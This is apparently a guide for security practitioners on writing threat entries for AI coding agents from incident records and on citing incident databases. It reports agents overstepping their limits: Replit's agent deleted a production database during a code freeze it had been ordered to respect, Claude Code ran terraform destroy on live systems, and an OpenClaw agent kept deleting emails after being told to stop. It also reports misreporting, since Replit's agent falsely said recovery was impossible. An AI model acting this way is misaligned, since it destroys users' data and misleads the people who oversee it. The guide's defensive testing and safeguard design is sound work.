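The codes help people find cases and check what a set of tests leaves out. If a company's tests for its payments agent all fall under ASI01, someone can look up AIR's ASI06 records and ask whether a similar failure could happen to the agent's memory. This works as well with ten such records as with a hundred.

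### Agents that destroy data without an attacker

Cases where an agent destroys data unprompted do not fit well in ATLAS, because its tactics are an attacker's goals. In the Replit deletion, nobody was trying to get in, stay hidden or cause damage. The closest technique is "Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation", but applying it would wrongly suggest an attack.

It would still bring up some useful advice. Two of the four mitigations that MITRE lists for this technique in the OpenClaw report could have helped at Replit: limiting the agent's tool permissions and requiring a person to approve its actions. Restricting tools when an agent handles untrusted data would probably have made no difference, since no one had fed the agent hostile content. Guardrails might have helped if they checked commands as well as looking for malicious text.

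The maturity label is more misleading. MITRE's report labels this technique Demonstrated, seven months after Replit's agent reportedly deleted a live database. That is consistent with MITRE's definitions, because only use by a threat actor makes a technique Realized, no matter how many agents delete databases on their own. But a reader could easily conclude that agents had destroyed data only in demonstrations.

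A threat model that starts from ATLAS can inherit this gap. The OpenClaw community's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, for example, documents "adversarial threats" to the platform, which would exclude the OpenClaw agent that kept deleting a user's emails despite orders to stop. In such cases, a practitioner should write "no adversary" in the ATLAS field and, if a technique's mitigations seem useful, cite the technique separately as a source of ideas. Kumar and colleagues leave ATLAS links optional and don't treat a missing link as meaningful.

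OWASP's list is more accommodating. The table below applies AIR's rules to cases described earlier in the report and doesn't reproduce AIR's own labels.

| Category | When it can hold a failure with no attacker | Possible case | Distinction that the code loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI02 | The agent had permission to use the tool but used it unsafely | Claude Cowork removes family photographs during a clean-up | Whether a mistake or an attacker led to the misuse |
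| ASI03 | The agent used access that was too broad or came from someone else | Kiro uses an engineer's inherited access | Whether anyone stole the access, and why the agent acted as it did |
| ASI08 | An error spread to other sessions, agents or workflows | A faulty access check from Lovable's agent reaches over 170 apps | What caused the original error |
| ASI09 | A person relied on a wrong answer and acted on it | Deloitte publishes a report with invented references | Whether anyone intended to deceive |
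| ASI10 | The agent went beyond its authorised scope | Replit's agent deletes a database during a code freeze | Whether the agent erred, disobeyed or was under an attacker's control |

The Replit case could fit ASI02 or ASI10, depending on what "privileges" and "scope" include. The agent's account allowed it to delete data, so the deletion was within its technical privileges, which suggests ASI02. Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* supports this reading, since it includes harm from ambiguous instructions or flawed planning even when the agent has permission to act. But ASI10 could also apply, because the user had told the agent to change nothing and the deletion was therefore outside its authorised scope.

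Sotiropoulos puts the case under ASI10. In his account, the agent invented a maintenance task, deleted the database and then gave misleading responses. The invented task could have been an ordinary error, but the misleading responses make ASI10 a better fit, because AIR's rule for that category covers deceptive conduct. AIR allows several codes, so using both is probably most accurate.

ASI10 still covers very different kinds of incident. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* describes it as the list's umbrella category for misalignment, but AIR's rule also includes agents operated by an adversary. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which human operators directed, would therefore receive the same code as the Replit deletion. Limiting what an agent's account can delete would have prevented the Replit deletion but done little to protect the organisations GTG-1002 targeted.

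If the team keeps the coding form's trigger and disclosure class beside the OWASP code, it can again distinguish attacks from failures that involve no adversary. A search for "ASI10" with "no-adversary failure" would then return the Replit case and leave out the espionage case. OWASP argues that safety and security are inseparable once agents have autonomy and tools, according to Cybersecurity News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026). That is a good reason to keep both kinds of case in one threat model, but the team still has to know which kind it is guarding against.

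### OWASP's incident round-ups

OWASP also publishes round-ups of recent incidents, which show how its own contributors apply the categories. OWASP (2026) describes its first-quarter edition, which covers 1 January to 11 April 2026, as not exhaustive. According to the website Claw Times, the edition has eight incidents, each with codes from both OWASP lists.

These round-ups mix different kinds of evidence. OWASP (2025) said that an edition from the previous year drew on online sources and direct reports, and included both documented exploits and research that uncovered vulnerabilities. It listed both a jailbreak of GPT-4.1 and a deepfake voice scam against banks. Someone building a threat model for agents would need to screen out the scam unless an agent had carried out part of it.

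The 2026 edition includes a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of sensitive data. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and exploit development. It is unclear from that summary whether the AI systems ran the attacks themselves (in AIR's terms, the agent acted) or only wrote code that people then ran (a person acted on its output). An OWASP code doesn't show which happened, so practitioners should use the round-up to find the case and take the causal role from the original investigation.

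## Writing a threat entry from several cases

A catalogue code such as ASI10 helps a practitioner find similar cases, but it is too general to test, so a threat entry has to be more specific. Writing the entry from several cases works best, because comparing them helps separate the details that mattered from incidental ones.

The example entry below covers a coding agent that destroys or disables a production system (the live system that customers use) with no attacker involved. Its evidence comes from the Replit deletion in July 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025, and the loss of DataTalks.Club's systems in February 2026. The people who lost data in the Replit and DataTalks.Club cases wrote detailed accounts, but Amazon disputes the press account of the AWS outage.

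### Replit's deleted database

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent by describing what he wanted in plain English. According to SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, eleven times in capital letters.

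The agent could reach the live data because Replit used a single database for development and production, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze was only an instruction, because Replit offered no way to enforce it.

After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

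Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. His confirmation is valuable evidence because Replit had the most to lose by admitting the failure.

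### DataTalks.Club's lost infrastructure

On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the systems behind DataTalks.Club's course platform. Alexey Grigorev, who managed the platform, gives an hour-by-hour account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata, 2026).

Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform decides what to create or delete using a "state file", which lists the resources it manages. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

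The loss followed in five steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing, and Claude began creating duplicates.
2. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources, stopped the process, and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.
3. While Claude was deleting them, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison.
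4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. Claude wrote that it could not continue as before and would run `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network and all the automated backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including over 1.9 million rows in one table. AWS found a copy that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion.

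Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands and for never fully testing his backups. His account is especially useful because he was watching, read what the agent proposed, and let it go ahead without checking what the command would delete.

### The AWS outage and Kiro

The AWS outage has no similarly detailed first-hand account. The Financial Times based its report on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers allowed Amazon's Kiro agent to make changes in mid-December 2025, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Gizmodo adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

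Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denies that AI caused it. It describes the event as extremely limited. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

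These accounts are more compatible than they appear. In its statement, Amazon does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also reports that an engineer had unusual permissions. The accounts differ mainly on whether to blame the permissions or the agent that used them. A threat entry can include both, since the outage may have required the two together.

Neither side is an ideal source. Amazon sells Kiro and benefits if customers blame the settings, while outsiders cannot check how the unnamed employees knew what happened. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document on a series of incidents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. The reported deletion is a reason to treat Amazon's public statements on the subject cautiously, but it does not establish what Kiro did in December.

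The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company. The entry should leave this outage out because the published accounts do not describe what an agent did.

Wang and colleagues state as fact that Kiro inherited an engineer's access and bypassed the two-person approval. A practitioner who takes the case from their paper should add "reportedly" to both claims.

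### What recurs and what is incidental

Putting the cases side by side makes the common features easier to find:

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority held | Could change live data because development and production shared a database | Could run Terraform commands on live systems | Reportedly worked through an engineer's role, which was broader than expected |
| Instruction given | Change nothing | Delete only the duplicates | Unknown, beyond permission to make certain changes |
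| Action taken | Deleted the database | Replaced the state file, then destroyed everything listed in it | Reportedly deleted and recreated the environment |
| Control missing or bypassed | No separation of databases; no enforced freeze | No deletion protection; no careful review; no independent backups | Two-person approval reportedly did not apply |
| Recovery | Lemkin restored the data | AWS restored a hidden copy after 24 hours | Service returned after about 13 hours; method unknown |

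In all three cases, the agent apparently had access to more than its user realised. Lemkin did not know that the databases were shared, Grigorev did not know that the state file had changed, and the Amazon engineer's role had more permissions than expected. No enforced control stopped the destructive action in any of the cases.

Only Replit's agent is known to have broken an explicit order. Grigorev let Claude run the command that caused the damage, and nobody has published Kiro's instructions. The false claim about recovery and the missing state file each appear in only one case. All three details belong in the entry's notes, where a practitioner can find them if a later case repeats one.

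Someone who knew only the Replit case might have written "A coding agent ignores a code freeze, destroys the database and lies about it." That is a memorable sentence, but it generalises from one vivid case. It would lead a team to test for obedience and honesty, and an agent could pass both tests and still do what Claude Code did to Grigorev. A better statement uses only what recurs:

> A coding agent doing ordinary work, with no attacker involved, deletes or disables part of a live system. This happens because the agent has more access than its user realises and no enforced control stops it.

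A fourth case, not used to draft the threat statement, can provide a quick check on it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, which supplies management software to rental businesses, after a Cursor agent deleted its data during a routine task. The statement fits this case because the agent's domain-management token also let it destroy production data.

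This supports the entry only modestly, because incident databases include few records of attempts that a control blocked. A fairer check would include some blocked attempts, for example from a company's own logs.

### Marking each step of the causal chain

The threat statement summarises a chain of events, and the evidence for some steps is much better than for others. A practitioner can mark each step with one of three labels:

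- **Observed:** a person or organisation with direct knowledge has described the step publicly, and nobody involved disputes it.
- **Inferred:** the step follows from other evidence, or depends on anonymous or disputed accounts.
- **Assumed:** nothing reliable in the case supports the step.

| Step | Replit | DataTalks.Club | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A user gives the agent ordinary work, and no attacker is involved | Observed | Observed | Inferred |
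| 2. The agent's access reaches further than the user realises | Observed | Observed | Inferred |
| 3. The agent misjudges what its action will affect | Assumed | Inferred | Assumed |
| 4. The agent carries out a destructive action | Observed | Observed | Inferred |
| 5. No enforced control stops it | Observed | Observed | Inferred |
| 6. The live system loses data or stops working | Observed | Observed | Observed |

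Step 2 is only inferred for Kiro because the claim that Kiro acted through the engineer's role depends mainly on unnamed sources. Amazon did confirm that the role was too broad. The Decoder mentions an internal Amazon postmortem on the outage. If Amazon published it, several of these marks could change.

Step 3 has the weakest support. In the DataTalks.Club case, Claude wrote that Terraform had created the resources and should therefore remove them, which suggests that it thought the state file listed only duplicates. Grigorev's account is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. There is no comparable evidence for the other two cases, so the threat statement leaves out why the agent chose to delete.

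Marking each step separately shows where evidence is missing. A single grade such as "well supported" would be fair for most of the chain but would hide the lack of evidence about the agent's reasons. A team might then try to correct a misjudgement that never happened.

### The agent's own explanation

When Lemkin questioned Replit's agent, it gave as its reason that it had panicked after its database queries returned nothing. Fortune reports that the agent "admitted" this, and SaaStr's account repeats it as part of the explanation for the deletion.

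An analyst should not use the agent's claim that it "panicked" as evidence of the cause. When asked to explain its conduct, a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did. A person might also say "panicked" after a similar mistake, so the model could have learned the phrase from human writing. A more direct reason for doubt is that the same agent had wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent said.

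Claude's statement to Grigorev is better evidence because Claude made it before acting and then ran the command it had announced. But the statement explains only why Claude preferred Terraform, not why it replaced the state file, which made the command so destructive.

An agent's later explanation of a failure can still suggest something to test. A team could run its agent 100 times with queries that return nothing and 100 times with normal results. If the agent deletes data much more often after empty results, the empty results probably contribute to the failure, whether or not the explanation about panic is accurate. Until a team runs such a test, the entry's notes should read "the agent later said that it panicked", and step 3 should stay marked as assumed.

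### Extending the entry to a worse outcome

Lemkin and Grigorev both recovered their data, and the AWS outage was limited. A threat model also has to consider worse outcomes. An analyst can extend the chain to include one, as long as the new steps are marked as strictly as the existing ones.

Suppose a software company stores medication records for clinics, and its coding agent deletes them:

| Step | Mark | Support |
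|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the live records | Observed | Replit and DataTalks.Club, with other kinds of data |
| The same command deletes the automated backups | Observed | DataTalks.Club |
| The agent wrongly tells staff that recovery is impossible | Observed | Replit |
| Staff believe it until the last recoverable copy expires | Assumed | None |
| The clinics have no other copy of the records | Assumed | None |
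| A doctor prescribes the wrong drug, and a patient is injured | Assumed | None |

The evidence does not cover the fourth step, but the step is plausible because hosting companies keep recoverable copies for a limited time. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan get seven days of history for a production database, and those on its more expensive plans get 28. A Core customer who believed a false answer for eight days could lose data that had been recoverable at first. Lemkin checked and got his data back, so his case shows only that an agent can give the false answer.

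The first three steps also need care, because each of them happened but not all in the same case. Replit's agent gave false information about recovery but did not destroy every copy, while Claude destroyed the backups but told Grigorev plainly, when he asked, that the database was gone. The sequence is therefore an assumption, even where every step was observed. If analysts treated such sequences as observed, they could build almost any disaster by taking one step from each of several real incidents.

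None of the three cases shows an agent resisting attempts to restore the data. A scenario in which the agent finds and deletes the restored copy would need another assumed step.

The extended version should be a separate entry, linked to the original, so that readers don't assume its severity is as well supported as the original outcome. The extended entry is still useful because a company can check some of its assumptions directly. For example, the company can ask the clinics whether they keep their own copies and find out how long its hosting provider keeps deleted data.

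### Turning the entry into a test

The DataTalks.Club case is the best basis for a test because Grigorev documented so many of its steps. A team can recreate the important conditions in a disposable copy of its own systems, filled with invented data:

1. Label one database as live and use Terraform to create several duplicates.
2. Give the agent the permissions it has in real work, and ask it to delete only the duplicates.
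3. Block the usual command for deleting one of the duplicates, so that the agent has to stop or find another way.
4. Leave an old state file that lists the live database in a folder the agent can read.
5. Record whether the agent tries to delete the live database and, separately, whether it succeeds.
6. Reset everything and repeat, for a total of 100 runs.

The number of attempts measures how the agent behaves, while the number of successes also depends on the controls around it. If the team recorded only successes, it couldn't tell whether a safe result meant that the agent behaved well or that a permission check stopped it.

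The team should test the agent as the company uses it. Wang and colleagues found that which of an agent's actions people can stop or undo depends on how a company has deployed it as well as on the underlying model. The same model can therefore fail a task under one set of permissions and approval prompts but not another. Good results that the model's developer obtained with different settings would not replace this test.

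A variation can cover the Replit case by adding a clear order to leave live systems alone. Another can put an employee in Grigorev's position and measure how often that person approves the destructive command.

### Choosing a safeguard

Based on this entry, the agent's account should have no permission to delete live resources or their backups, or to change the settings that protect them. This safeguard does not depend on why the agent acts.

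Each part of this rule draws on the cases. Removing permission to delete live data would have protected Lemkin's database even if the agent had ignored every instruction. The rule includes backups because the command that deleted Grigorev's live data also deleted his automated backups. The part about settings comes from his repairs. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but he notes that someone can still remove it from the command line. An agent with enough permission could do the same.

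Even when development and production are separate, an agent may have an indirect way to delete production data. Replit's current documentation says its agent edits only the development database, but when the user publishes the app, changes to the database's structure, including deleted tables, also apply to production. If the agent deletes a table in development and the user publishes without noticing, the live table could be deleted too. A team testing this kind of safeguard should include the publishing step.

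Human approval is weaker on its own. Amazon's mandatory peer review may prevent some mistakes, but Grigorev effectively reviewed Claude's command and found it reasonable. He had caught the earlier error when he saw a long list of resources that should not have been there. An approval request that listed everything due for deletion might have alerted him again.

If an agent's permissions are restricted, someone else must carry out the legitimate deletions. Grigorev now goes much further and runs every Terraform command himself, which makes the agent a good deal less convenient. A company could let its agent delete temporary resources freely but require a person to delete live ones through a separate account.

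### What would show the entry to be wrong

A threat entry should make claims that a test could contradict. This one claims that an agent doing ordinary work will sometimes attempt a destructive action on a live system, and that an enforced control can prevent the damage. The team can check both by running the test twice, once with the agent's normal permissions and once with the restricted account.

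| Result | What to do with the entry |
|---|---|
| The agent sometimes tries to delete the live database, and succeeds only with normal permissions | Keep it |
| The live database disappears despite the restricted account | Correct it, because it has missed a route to the damage |
| The agent tries only when the old state file is present | Narrow it to agents that mistake their target |
| The agent deletes live data only when a user orders it to | Treat the problem as one of general access control |
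| The agent never tries | Consider narrowing it, but only after more varied tests |

The fourth result would support Amazon's claim about Kiro that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. If so, the entry is too broad, because it describes excessive permissions and the agent is incidental.

Amazon is right that the safeguard is an ordinary access control, which would also stop a careless engineer. But a conventional script deletes what its author wrote it to delete, whereas Claude Code switched to a far more destructive method on its own initiative when it could not continue with the first. If a company's agent does this in tests, its choice of method adds a risk that reviewing human staff's permissions would not reveal.

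The last result is easy to overinterpret. If the agent's true rate of attempts were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 runs:

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A company that gave the agent 1,000 such jobs a year could then expect about 30 attempts. Seeing no attempts in 100 runs is therefore a reason to vary the task and test again, not to give the agent permission to delete live data.

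### The finished entry

The completed entry can fit on a page, and its fields can serve as a template for others:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Coding agent destroys or disables a live system, with no attacker |
| Threat statement | While doing ordinary work, a coding agent deletes or disables part of a live system, because its access reaches further than its user realises and no enforced control stops it |
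| Evidence | AI Incident Database incidents 1152 (Replit), 1424 (DataTalks.Club) and 1442 (Kiro, disputed) |
| Weakest step | Why the agent chose a destructive action: inferred in one case, assumed in two |
| Worst documented outcome | Loss of a production database and its automated backups, restored after 24 hours |
| Incidental details | Code freeze, false claim about recovery, missing state file |
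| Catalogue codes | OWASP ASI02, with ASI10 for Replit; no adversary in ATLAS |
| Test | Ask the agent to delete duplicates beside a live database, with the usual method blocked |
| Safeguard | No permission to delete live resources or backups, or to change their protection |
| Revise if | The damage occurs despite the safeguard, or the agent acts only on a user's order to delete live data |

A copied headline does the most damage in the "worst documented outcome" field. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes "permanent data loss" to the incident, although Lemkin recovered the data. Its entry on Kiro, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), presents "unauthorized changes" and at least two AWS outages as facts, despite Amazon's denials. Software generated both summaries from news coverage. An analyst who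 copied them would have overstated the harm in the Replit case and treated a disputed account of the Kiro case as settled.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) is written more carefully. Its description uses "reportedly" throughout, and the editors attached Amazon's statement alongside the press reports. However, the machine-generated MIT labels on the same page list AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes. The analyst should fill in the entry from the attached reports and use the labels only for searching.

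Once the team starts testing, it also needs to keep its own results separate from the incidents. If its agent deletes the practice database in 12 of 100 runs, the team should record that as a demonstrated capability on a separate line, with the date, the agent's version and the permissions it had. Adding those 12 deletions to the evidence field would make the entry appear to have 15 real cases when it has three, one of them disputed.

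## Citing incident records so that others can check them

The coding-agent entry lists incidents 1152, 1424 and 1442 as evidence. A reviewer can use those numbers to find the records, but can't tell which source supports which step of the entry, or what each record contained when the analyst read it. Editors can revise a record at any time, so the description of incident 1424 may be different a year from now. A citation that others can check needs the date the analyst read the record and a named source, as well as the incident number.

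### What each identifier names

The AI Incident Database has separate identifiers for incidents and the reports about them. Incident 1424 is its record of the deletion at DataTalks.Club, and Report 7027 is Grigorev's own account, one of the two sources for that record. If a writer cites only the incident number, readers have to guess which source the writer used.

| Identifier | What it names | Promise never to reuse it | After a merger or retirement |
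|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database incident number, such as 1424 | An event or traceable episode | No explicit promise | The old number redirects to the surviving record |
| AI Incident Database report number, such as 7027 | One source document | No explicit promise | Unclear |
| AIAAIC ID | An incident or controversy | Unclear | Unclear |
| OECD monitor's dated code | A cluster of news articles | No explicit promise | Unclear |
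| AIR code, such as AIR-2025-0061 | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Yes | Renamed records redirect |
| ATLAS case-study code, such as AML.CS0048 | An attack or demonstration | Unclear | Unclear; cite the ATLAS release |
| CVE number, such as CVE-2025-32711 | A flaw in software | Unclear, though CVE exists to provide consistent references | Check the entry's current status |

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR, 2026) has the clearest rule on record codes. Enkrypt AI promises on the site never to change or reuse a code, and says that renamed records redirect. The site's permanent links use a different web address from the registry, so they could break even if the registry stays online. A citation should therefore print the full code as well as link to the record.

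The AI Incident Database's rule is less complete. Atherton and McGregor write that a retired incident number redirects to the record that replaced it. Reusing the number would break that redirect, so reuse seems unlikely, but they do not rule it out in their guide. They also accept that editors may have to remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, but they do not say where its number would then lead.

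The OECD's codes include the date of the news, which can differ from the date of the event. The code for OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) is dated 7 March, nine days after the DataTalks.Club deletion. The OECD does not promise in its published methodology that the codes are permanent.

AIAAIC's records also have their own codes. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), a comparison of how databases document incidents, lists a field called "AIAAIC ID#". It is unclear what happens to a code when AIAAIC merges or removes a record, so a citation should include the record's title and year as well.

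Shortening a code can make it ambiguous. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a collection of weaknesses in AI systems, restarts its numbering every year. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, its 2022 entries run from V001 to V013 and its 2023 entries from V001 to V027. "AVID V001" could therefore mean either of two vulnerabilities. A threat entry that cites "incident 36" without naming the database is also ambiguous.

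Two codes for the same case can also refer to different things. CVE-2025-32711 identifies the flaw behind EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, while AIR-2025-0039 identifies the researchers' disclosure of that flaw. If criminals had used the flaw before Microsoft fixed it, the CVE number would have stayed the same, but their attack might have needed a second AIR record. An analyst should cite the CVE number for a claim about the software and the AIR code for a claim about what happened.

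### Keeping identifiers apart from classifications

In software security, individual flaws have CVE numbers, while types of flaw, such as failing to check a user's input, have codes from a separate list called Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). If analysts put a flaw under the wrong type, they can correct its CWE code without changing its CVE number, so articles that cite the CVE number still point to the right flaw.

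Similarly, a patient's hospital record number stays the same when a doctor changes the diagnosis. If the number contained the diagnosis, each correction would require a new number, and old letters would refer to a record that no longer existed.

Kumar and colleagues modelled AIR on CVE and CWE. Two of its records turned out to involve components that were not AI. The curators labelled both records "not AI" and kept them in the registry under their original codes, so a reader who follows a citation to either will still find it and see that the case no longer supports a claim about agents.

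The record for incident 1424 changed in a similar but smaller way. One copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* page lists "Agentic AI system" among the systems involved, while the database's *AWS RDS* page lists "AI agent systems" for the same incident. The editors now prefer the second term. A saved search for the first could miss the incident, but readers could still find it from a citation that gives its number.

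The separation also lets people disagree about an incident's category while agreeing on which event they mean. The AI Incident Database lets groups apply their own taxonomies, and each taxonomy has its own editor. Two groups can therefore classify incident 1424 differently and still cite the same number.

A team should also use neutral codes in its own catalogue, such as "TE-014" for the coding-agent entry. If it used "ASI10-03" and later decided that ASI02 fit better, it would have to choose between a misleading code and broken references in its test reports. The OWASP category can go in a separate field, with the version of the list that the team used.

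### A citation pattern

In their guide of 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor ask researchers to cite the specific incident page and the underlying reports they used. They also advise against naming private individuals who suffered harm just because a source does. For example, an entry about a mistaken payment might need to mention "a supplier" but probably doesn't need to name the supplier's bookkeeper.

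A threat entry needs a little more detail, because readers may use the citation to decide how to test or restrict an agent. The pattern below adds what the source supports, whether the harm was real, and how confident the analyst is. The access date is an example.

| Part of the citation | Filled in for incident 1424 |
|---|---|
| Record identifier | Incident 1424 |
| Database | AI Incident Database |
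| Snapshot or access date | Live page, accessed 12 November 2026 |
| Primary report | Report 7027: Alexey Grigorev, "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS", 2026 |
| What it supports | Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` on live systems; the command deleted the database and its automated backups; AWS restored the database about 24 hours later |
| Realised or demonstrated | Realised: the course platform was offline for about a day |
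| Confidence | High for the deletion and recovery; lower for why Claude acted as it did |

In running text, most of this fits into two lines:

> AI Incident Database, incident 1424, accessed 12 November 2026; report 7027 (Grigorev, 2026). The record describes realised harm. Confidence is high that the deletion and recovery happened, but lower about the agent's reasons.

"What it supports" is the part people are most likely to leave out, and it helps a reviewer the most. If an entry cites incident 1424 for the claim that one command can delete backups along with live data, the reviewer can look for that claim in the report without checking the whole story. Analysts should also copy the supporting passage into their notes. For a claim about the recovery, for example, they could copy the sentence in Grigorev's post on alexeyondata that begins "The database was fully restored".

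### Choosing the primary report

The primary report should come from someone with direct knowledge of the event, if such a source exists, because retellings can change important details. The second source for incident 1424, report 7028, is Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026), which retells Grigorev's post. Grigorev wrote that Claude proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. In the retelling, Claude ran the command to prepare for setting everything up correctly.

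That difference would affect the test in the coding-agent entry, which follows Grigorev's account. A team relying on the retelling might instead ask its agent to rebuild a system and miss the behaviour that caused the damage.

The two reports also count as only one source for the deletion, since Tom's Hardware took its facts from Grigorev. The OECD's entry relies on "the founder's account" too, so listing all three as independent confirmation would count Grigorev's account three times.

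Primary reports can contain inconsistencies too. Grigorev's text puts the last backup at 2 a.m., while the caption to one of his screenshots puts it at 00:24. A difference in time zones might explain this. The discrepancy doesn't affect the threat entry, but someone citing the report for the exact time should give both.

### Grading confidence

Kumar and colleagues gave each AIR record a confidence label based largely on its source. They preferred an original source (a vendor, researcher, security advisory, court or regulator) and accepted a secondary report at medium confidence when the original was unavailable. They rated 457 records high-confidence and 30 medium-confidence.

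A threat entry labels each step of the causal chain separately, so a single label for a whole record can be too coarse. The citation for incident 1424 therefore has separate labels for the deletion and the agent's reasons.

Analysts should check what a confidence score measures before copying it from another tool. The MIT tracker gives each incident a "classification confidence", which applies to the labels that a language model chose. The score for a "privacy violation" label could be very high even if the story later proves false.

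### Wording an allegation

A record number shows that a case met a database's entry rules, which don't require proof that the event happened as described. Kumar and colleagues note that a quotation in AIR establishes that a source made a claim, but doesn't validate every detail of it. An OECD code is even weaker evidence, because software can assign one to an article that discusses agents in general and describes no particular event.

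It would be wrong to write "Incident 1442 confirms that Kiro deleted an AWS environment," because the record documents that newspapers reported the deletion and that Amazon disputes their account. The wording should follow what the sources establish. Atherton and McGregor's rules for incident titles work equally well in a threat entry. The payments-agent examples below are invented.

| What the sources establish | How to word it | Example |
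|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a claim in the press or a lawsuit | Use "allegedly" or "reportedly", and name who makes the claim | "A supplier alleges in a lawsuit that the agent paid the wrong account" |
| The company admits the event but disputes its cause | State the event plainly and attribute each explanation | "AWS Cost Explorer failed in one region. Amazon blames access settings; unnamed employees blame Kiro" |
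| A court or regulator makes a formal finding | State the finding and name the body | "The regulator found that the company had no approval step for large payments" |
| The company settles without admitting fault | Keep describing the conduct as alleged | "The company settled a claim over an alleged mistaken payment" |
| People dispute whether AI was involved | Attribute the judgement | "The bank's investigators concluded that an AI agent sent the payment" |

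Copying the word "reportedly" from the database is not enough to show how strong the evidence is in a particular case, because the editors use the word out of general caution. It appears three times in the description of incident 1424, although the person who let the command run has described the deletion publicly and accepted the blame. It also appears in the description of incident 1442, for an account that Amazon disputes.

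A citation is more informative when it names the source of the claim. For example, "Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club production database, according to Alexey Grigorev, who managed it" shows who made the claim and why he was in a position to know. For the Replit deletion, an analyst can state the event directly and add that Replit's chief executive confirmed it.

The OECD asks people not to report information from its monitor as its official view. "The OECD found that Claude Code destroyed 2.5 years of data" would go against that request, and it would also be misleading because AWS restored the data. It would be more accurate to cite "a software-written summary in the OECD monitor", but an analyst who has read Grigorev's report does not need to cite the summary as evidence.

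### Live pages and snapshots

The live page is usually better for citing a single case, because it includes the latest corrections. To cite a total, the analyst needs a snapshot, which is a dated copy of the whole database, because nobody else can reproduce a count from a website that has since changed.

The AI Incident Database's developers tell users on its *Apps and Summaries* page not to treat the database as a "static data product". Routine clean-up can change the numbers. Suppose 40 incidents have the tag "Agentic AI system" and another 60 have "AI agent systems". If editors merge the first tag into the second, the count for the second rises from 60 to 100 with no new incidents. Someone comparing two undated searches might report that agent incidents had risen by two-thirds.

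Atherton and McGregor advise editors to find patterns in a snapshot and then check important findings against the live site. An analyst can likewise run all counts on one snapshot, record its date, and open the live page for every case the threat entry cites.

When figures have passed through several organisations, the citation should include each step. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) is a good model. Its suggested citation credits the AI Incident Database, the AI Index report through which the figures came, and Our World in Data's own processing. One copy gives the date of the archived page, 4 March 2026, and the date of retrieval, 17 April 2026. With these details, a reader who finds a discrepancy can tell which version to check and where an error might have entered.

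### Corrections and dead links

The databases do not always record later developments in a case. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to change a description only when new information alters the essential event, the harm or the role of the AI system, and they make notes about later developments optional. A missing update is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened since, and an analyst who relies on a disputed case should also search for news about it.

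Two features of the AI Incident Database help with checking. Each incident page links to its history, and a separate page lists reports flagged for possible problems. If a cited report appears on that list, the analyst should reread it before relying on the entry again.

The OECD monitor is more likely to leave an old error uncorrected. According to the OECD's methodology, the monitor's software writes the summary when it adds an entry, so a later correction may never reach the text. The DataTalks.Club summary needed correcting on the day it appeared, because Grigorev's account of the loss already included the recovery.

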